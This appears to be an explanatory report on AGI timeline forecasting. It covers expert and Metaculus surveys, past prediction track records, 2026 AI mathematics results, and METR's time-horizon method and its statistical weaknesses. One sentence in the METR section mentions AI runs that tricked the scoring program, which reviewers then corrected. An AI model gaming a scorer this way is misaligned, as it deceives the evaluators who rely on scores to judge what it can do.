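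The blogger titotal wrote a full analysis of the problem and discussed it with the institute, which quickly corrected its report. In the corrected version, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The original claim was easy to quote, but citing LEAP for a "23% chance of rapid progress by 2030" repeats the error.

Wave 8's AGI question avoids this problem because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree. The 80% is therefore a probability, though of the outcome of a vote.

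### Metaculus

The most widely quoted public forecast comes from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question that Barnett (2020) wrote for Metaculus. In late 2026, the median forecast is 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters.

To count, one unified software system must pass several tests. It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which it exchanges text, images and audio files with human judges, who try to catch it out with difficult questions. It must also score highly on questions from many academic fields, solve programming problems like those set in job interviews, and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same rules.

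The Metaculus milestone is probably easier to reach than LEAP's AGI, since two hours of conversation and three specific tests cover far less than every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus also sets no limit on cost and doesn't require anyone to sell the system. But a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that did every office job brilliantly could satisfy LEAP and fail on Metaculus because it couldn't handle the small parts of a model car, while one that passed all four Metaculus tests might still fall short of LEAP's definition because it couldn't manage a project for a month.

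The Metaculus forecast has changed a lot, and not always in the same direction. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the median for January 2022 as 2055. Later figures come from Metaculus, except the March 2026 figure, which comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

| When | Median date |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | 2055 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
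| Late 2026 | April 2030 |

The latest median is within two weeks of the one from early 2025, but in between, forecasters pushed the date back three and a half years and then brought it forward again. The expected wait has shrunk from about five years to less than three and a half. Some of the movement in the median may come from a change in who was forecasting, since about 400 people joined between early 2025 and late 2026.

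In early 2025 the forecasters also gave a 25% chance of arrival by October 2026. That date has passed and the question is still open, which is consistent with the forecast, since they gave this outcome a 75% chance.

Metaculus forecasters are self-selected, and many of them read the same material. The question's page lists factors that users consider important, including the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, which forecasts an intelligence explosion in 2027. If the Metaculus date moves earlier after such a post, the change partly reflects that forecast and should not count as independent confirmation of it.

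### Why the groups disagree

In March 2026, a month before LEAP's survey opened, the Metaculus median was September 2032, already more than seventeen years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050. The gap therefore doesn't seem to come from Metaculus updating its forecast since LEAP's spring survey. Metaculus also allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives, so the fairer comparison is with LEAP's overall median of about 2057, which widens the gap. The definitions must explain some of it, and the choice of forecasters probably explains much of the rest.

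Half of the forecasters described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, loosely characterises them as junior AI professionals with views that are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. Three quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. People who believe that AGI is close and dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety and to answer a forecasting survey, so the forecasters' agreement is partly a result of how the group formed, though they may still be right.

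Professional background seems to make little difference to forecasts in LEAP. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in pairs across its early questions. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that the professions largely expect similar futures, contrary to the popular idea that economists are sceptics and industry staff are enthusiasts.

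By contrast, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading AI companies that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the size of this divide. But LEAP could easily miss it, because only about a quarter of its industry group worked at the five leading companies, and the rest would dilute their answers. Many of LEAP's questions were also about practical matters such as electricity use and self-driving taxis, on which lab researchers have no special reason to disagree with professors.

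Individuals disagree with each other far more than professions do. When asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from AI-discovered drugs, the most optimistic quarter of LEAP experts answered at least 50%, and the most pessimistic quarter answered 10% or less. The median answer, 25%, represents neither group well.

Superforecasters and experts, by contrast, give AGI dates only three years apart. Their agreement is reassuring if the superforecasters reached their dates independently, but a sensible forecaster with no background in AI would start from what the experts think. The public generally expects slower progress than either group. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, the median member of the public said 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028.

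So far, researchers and trained forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress in the short term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found this for a coding benchmark, and Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found it more widely.

Surveys are the best evidence of the range of informed opinion, and they show that the range is very wide. Some serious experts expect AGI within five years, but others do not. A median date, however, leaves out the forecasters' reasons. The institute collects written explanations from its panelists, and in Wave 4 it found that forecasters who expected similar outcomes often disagreed deeply about why. Some saw the growth in data centres as a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without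 hiring more people.

Panelists who give the same date for different reasons may need to respond differently to new evidence, but a survey that records only their dates would show them as agreeing. One might say 2050 because she expects investment in computing power to collapse by 2030, and another because he thinks language models will never learn to do long projects. If investment is still growing in 2031, she should move her date earlier, but he has no reason to.

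## How earlier dated predictions turned out

The most famous early forecasts of human-level AI gave dates that were far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, reportedly said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected the exponential growth of computing to bring humanlike abilities by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website that quotes all three, says Moravec was right about the hardware.

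A list of failed predictions can't show how typical they were, and cautious predictions get less publicity. In the 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists as there were people who had made well-known public predictions. Most of those surveyed correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

Any tally of past forecasts is also biased, because until AGI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong. For example, a 1970 forecast that AGI would take two hundred years could not be shown to be too pessimistic until AGI arrived. Every AGI forecast that has failed so far was therefore too early, and that would be true even if forecasters as a group had no bias.

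For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala took 95 predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single date for human-level AI. In 34 of them (36%), the date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. One popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody will check the forecast during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

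Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on some other kind of reasoning, so a few people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers and 27% of those from other AI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, so the clustering remained after the correction.

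A forecast that is always about twenty years away contains little information, and the best-known recent surveys fit this pattern. The 2047 date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey and LEAP's 2050 date from 2026 were both 24 years away when respondents gave them. Either date could still be right, but the pattern is a reason to look at how forecasters have done on questions whose outcomes are now known.

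### Eighteen months of forecasts

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thought a reader would have done fairly well by expecting whatever the leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

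| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

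Todd made the two benchmark forecasts as a member of the LEAP panel, where he was more optimistic than most members. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach the high nineties until 2030. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given. For the other two, progress was much faster than he had predicted.

He gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. He also misjudged the shape of the curve by expecting scores to rise by a constant number of points. Steady progress on a logarithmic scale multiplies a score by the same factor in each period of the same length. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, a model at 10% would reach 20% after another period of that length, whereas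 adding two points would give 12%.

Todd chose which forecasts to feature, and he had an interest in the result because critics had accused his 2025 article of repeating industry hype. He also now thinks one of his own forecasts, that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, may have been too optimistic.

A group that already expected fast progress did better on benchmarks. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% predicted, 82% actual) and too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs (88% predicted, 80.9% actual). Even this group underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

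The forecasters' accuracy on FrontierMath was partly due to when they answered. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast made before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 was below the 24% that o3 scored that month. These early respondents, like Todd, had underestimated the pace of progress. People who answered after the announcement could take o3's result into account, and they gave much higher figures.

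### The 2022 tournament

A test longer than eighteen months gives a similar result. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and four of those concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, show how likely each group thought the outcome that happened was.

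| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single outcome that the superforecasters had given a 9% chance would be weak evidence against them. Four unlikely outcomes are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how closely they are linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. But better language models contributed to all four, and with the strongest possible link the chance would be 2.3%, the lowest of the four figures. The superforecasters look badly wrong either way, though if the outcomes were that closely linked, they made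 one large mistake rather than four.

The participants underestimated progress in AI but were too optimistic about two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they did.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The institute points out that the formula had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly.

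### Two forecasts overtaken in 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third among the 421 forecasters of 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes her 14 January forecast of the best model's 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would give somewhat under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. She put only a 20% chance on anything above about 40 hours.

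Within weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. If that horizon kept doubling at the old rate, it would reach roughly 35 hours in ten months. Cotra thought the doubling had also sped up, and in March she replaced her forecast of 24 hours with a guess of more than 100.

Cotra marked her forecast wrong ten months early, based on a very uncertain measurement. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure could have been barely above January's or far above her year-end estimate. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which makes the bottom of that interval seem unlikely. Cotra also doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to measure the year-end figure. If it can't, her new forecast may be impossible to score.

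Forecasts from LEAP's spring 2026 survey were met or nearly met even sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record 80% time horizon was an hour and a half. The median member of the public expected it to reach 3 hours by the end of the year, the median expert 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos preview. That exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

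### The mathematics forecast

Forecasters' largest recent error was about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve an open problem of that rank in about 2054, according to Todd. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that respondents a year earlier had expected it in 27 years, or around 2050. The expected date therefore moved later while models were getting noticeably better at mathematics.

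LEAP's experts were less pessimistic, partly because their question was easier. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, and a 10% chance by 2027. Todd, usually among the optimists, put the 2027 chance at 7%. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave AI at least a 50% chance by 2030.

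The first sign that these dates were too late came in May 2026, when AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician wrote that he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. He bet that AI would soon solve many more problems that nobody could later dismiss as easier than they had looked.

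He won that bet within months. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was around 9%. About a third of the 372 results were not full solutions, according to the same paper. But each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, less than a mathematician's weekly salary.

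On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

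In December 2024, researchers expected to wait about thirty years, but the wait was less than two. A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance of happening within thirty years, with the same chance in each year until it happens, gives it less than a 5% chance of happening in the first two. If the Riemann hypothesis had been the only problem solved, the error could have been bad luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation because hundreds of lesser problems were solved in the same autumn.

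The wording of the questions matters, but not enough to make the forecasts accurate. Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, so someone who required AI to solve a problem alone could exclude the Riemann hypothesis. The people who coordinated OpenAI's agents on Navier–Stokes were mathematicians too, but Daily Baltic reports that they did not contribute expertise on the problem. LEAP's question counted substantial help from AI, so the Riemann proof easily satisfies it. A forecast of when somebody would collect the prize money for an AI solution would still be open, since nobody has collected it.

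Armstrong and Sotala argued that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning progress that comes from a lot of routine work, and bad at predicting insight. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis. They took the problem's age as a hint that a proof was probably not close, but thought any forecast would need very wide error bars. In 2025, Todd similarly expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof no matter how it was found.

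Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Leaders' predictions about particular abilities

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the eleven predictions it follows, with one hit and four misses. The hit was the Olympiad gold medal, on which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet with the researcher Paul Christiano. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, enough for gold by the contest's own standard.

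The misses are less clear-cut. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger graded this on employment, and the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows that the advice was bad, but the prediction itself was about how well the best software could read scans by 2021, which employment doesn't measure.

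Altman's suggestion that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 is similarly hard to score because the phrase is ambiguous. At the end of that year, the best model METR had tested completed about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. A company that gave such agents small coding jobs all day could reasonably say that they had joined its workforce, although it couldn't have left them alone with a project for a month. The Ledger counts the prediction as missed, which is fair if "join" means working as an employee does, but Altman could object that he only said agents "might" join.

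In March 2025 Amodei made the more specific prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest. The Ledger counts this as a miss too. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, eighteen months after Amodei spoke. If he meant code at Anthropic, he was late by at most a year, because the share may have passed 90% before then. That is at the slow end of Todd's rule for company leaders. If he meant all code, the filing is not enough to judge the prediction, because banks and carmakers do not write software the way an AI company does.

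The percentage of code written by AI can also mislead. If a programmer who writes 100 lines a day starts using an AI that adds 900 more, AI writes 90% of the code, even though the programmer still writes as much as before. The percentage also doesn't measure whether the extra 900 lines are useful.

OpenAI's goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 is the only success among these three, by the company's own account. That is difficult to check because an intern might run assigned experiments or spend a summer on their own project, and a system could be good at the first job but very bad at the second.

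### From near-term errors to AGI dates

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress, but this does not establish that their AGI dates are too late, because most of the errors concern benchmark scores, mathematics and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and in October 2026 he judged that they had been right. That forecast was easy to get right because "large" is vague, but anyone who had predicted mass unemployment from the benchmark scores would have been wrong. The 421 forecasters of 2025 overestimated how worried Americans would be about technology. They expected 2% to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

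The recent errors also have a common cause. The models that raised scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro also completed longer tasks and brought in more revenue, so a forecaster who underestimated how long the post-2024 pace of progress would last would have been too low on all four measures. The four misses therefore provide little more evidence than one would. If progress slows in 2027, forecasters who raise their estimates now could be too high on every measure in a year.

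Short-run accuracy doesn't show whose AGI date to trust either. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it sooner. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still think benchmarks have little to do with AGI. The 2022 tournament also found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks.

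Some long-range forecasts still look hard to defend. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the specialists gave 9%. The superforecasters had given the last four AI outcomes an average chance of about 10%, and that record does not justify the confidence that 1% implies.

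How far to move an AGI date depends on what the forecaster thinks AI still lacks. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 has a median of 2050, then learns that AI is improving twice as fast as she had assumed. If everything AGI requires is improving at that speed, the remaining 24 years become 12 and her median moves to 2038. But if she expected half of the wait to come from something benchmarks don't measure, such as learning on the job over many months, only the other 12 years shrink to six, and her median moves to 2044.

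## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters who extrapolate measure how fast something has been growing, assume it will keep growing at the same rate, and calculate when it will reach a chosen level. For AGI timelines, they usually extrapolate METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 groups of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A typical task is to write a function or train a small model. Each comes with a scoring program that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

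METR then times skilled professionals on the tasks, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals average about five years of relevant experience. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

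Next, the AI attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program, and correct the scores. METR then fits a curve to the results, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out in full. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task in human time. METR fits h and b separately to each AI's results. The curve is logistic, or S-shaped, when plotted against the logarithm of task length. The chance of success is near 1 for very short tasks, near 0 for very long ones, and falls most steeply in between.

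When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2 whatever b is, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take two invented models that both have a 50% horizon of two hours:

| Task length | Success with b = 1 | Success with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

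The first model has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, and the second has one of 7.5 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b). The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the 80% horizons of real models at roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean the AI has an even chance on each one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour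 task.

### From seconds to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and nearly an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. METR's accompanying post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), allowed for anywhere from one to four doublings a year. METR wrote that if the six-year trend continued for another two to four years, general-purpose agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks.

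Ten months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the larger task set and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time now depended much more on where the trend line started:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds 196 days up to seven months. The top row is a weak test of the new tasks because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. In both columns, progress looks faster the later the trend line begins, and the next section explains why the trend steepened. The columns differ because the new tasks changed METR's estimates for the same models. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR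 thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

These are the 50% horizons for some of the leading models, with METR's 95% intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 (spring 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (summer 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
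| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (by May 2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos because METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure such a strong model, and it warned that the same problem affects all figures above 16 hours. The 80% horizon, about three hours, was more reliable because the test set has many more tasks of that length.

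Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that models could complete longer tasks in METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, summarises the main results: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

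A rough check supports that rate. Going from one hour to 40 takes about 5.3 doublings, and Astra came about eighteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which means one doubling about every three and a half months. The check is rough because METR measured the two models with different tasks. Astra also reached a working week about six months before the earliest date in METR's 2025 extrapolation, but that extrapolation was about a wide range of work, and Astra's result comes mainly from technical tasks.

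### Extending the line to a working year

A working year of 50 40-hour weeks is 2,000 hours. That is 50 times the current horizon of about 40 hours, or about 5.6 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-year horizon in May 2028, about 20 months after Astra's release in September 2026. At the long-run rate of one every seven months, it would take about 40 months, until around the end of 2029.

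Errors in the starting point have a limited effect. If today's true horizon is only 20 hours, the calculation needs one more doubling, which adds 3.6 months at the fast rate or seven at the slow one. But an error in the doubling time is repeated at every step. Reaching a horizon of one working year also takes longer at 80% reliability than at 50%. If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, it takes about 2.3 more doublings, or eight months at the fast rate and sixteen at the slow one.

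All of these dates assume that growth remains exponential. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date, and found that the exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better. It rejected an S-shaped curve, in which growth eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But METR points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. The measurements so far are therefore weak evidence that growth will not flatten before the horizon reaches 2,000 hours. Some of the calculated models described later assume instead that doubling times will get shorter.

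### Few long tasks, uncertain human times

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. (Cotra's count of 19, mentioned earlier, covered only software engineering tasks longer than eight hours.) METR's analysis of its own assumptions suggests that 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could take a human only four.

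Errors in METR's estimates of task length can inflate the longest horizons. Suppose ten tasks each take eight hours, but METR's estimates range from three hours to twenty. An AI that solves the tasks listed at twenty hours seems to have a very long horizon, even though it has only done eight-hour work. METR tried to estimate the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR had little confidence in the exact figure and could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

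Fitting a logistic curve can also give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. The curve predicts that a strong model will succeed on almost 100% of very easy tasks, but real models sometimes fail them. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. METR showed this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

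A handful of tasks can move the result just as far. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Both leaving out the public tasks and correcting for noise gives 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half the published figure and at the bottom of its interval.

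Many of these problems are worse for Opus 4.6 than for earlier models because few tasks in the set were still hard for it. METR can estimate a 50% horizon well only if it has both shorter tasks that the model usually solves and longer tasks that it usually fails. When the model solves most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies near or beyond the edge of the data, where the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

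METR accepts most of this criticism, and much of it comes from METR's own staff. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, ahead of the statistics, and says its published intervals already allow for that error. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build much longer tasks, and it added some in November. The new tasks should help with the exhausted task set, but they make human times harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates, and paying several engineers to spend weeks on each task would be expensive.

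In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or unusually slow, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR also discards failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for those failures raised horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowers them.

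The doubling time depends on ratios, so it wouldn't change if METR misjudged the length of every task by the same factor. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, a rise from one hour to eight is really a rise from two hours to sixteen, which is still three doublings. Even an error of a factor of 2.3 in today's horizon would shift the projected date for tasks that take a working year by only about four months at the recent rate, or eight at the long-run rate.

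An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more, and ErnestScribbler identified a possible one that the public data can't test. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, METR's figures would understate how long an ordinary professional would take on the long tasks but be about right for the short ones, and horizons would have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check.

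### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

On METR's chart, a rise from three minutes to 30 takes up the same space as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, since both multiply the horizon by ten. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, asked whether the two rises are equally difficult for an AI. They used METR's results for 26 models to estimate how difficulty relates to the time a task takes humans, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time.

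METR's assumption held up fairly well for most task lengths, but the curve was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The curve also predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than the best version of METR's method, on all twelve measures tried. Most of the improvement came from models whose horizons METR had placed between two and 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era, while the two methods nearly agreed for the strongest models.

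Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They scored each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's chart almost perfectly. So the chart probably tracks some real aspect of the models' capability, but translating that ability into hours is doubtful.

Extrapolation depends heavily on that step. Version 1.1 has no tasks above 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that point. If tasks between 40 and 400 hours were about equally difficult, as those between two and 30 minutes are, the horizon could jump tenfold after a modest improvement. If difficulty rose more steeply there, the horizon would grow slowly even if models kept improving as fast as before. The working-year dates of 2028 and 2029 assume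 that neither happens.

### Work that a program cannot score

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and a definite test of success, and a newcomer could start it without knowing the project's history. METR therefore suggests comparing its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the code might need much less time. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

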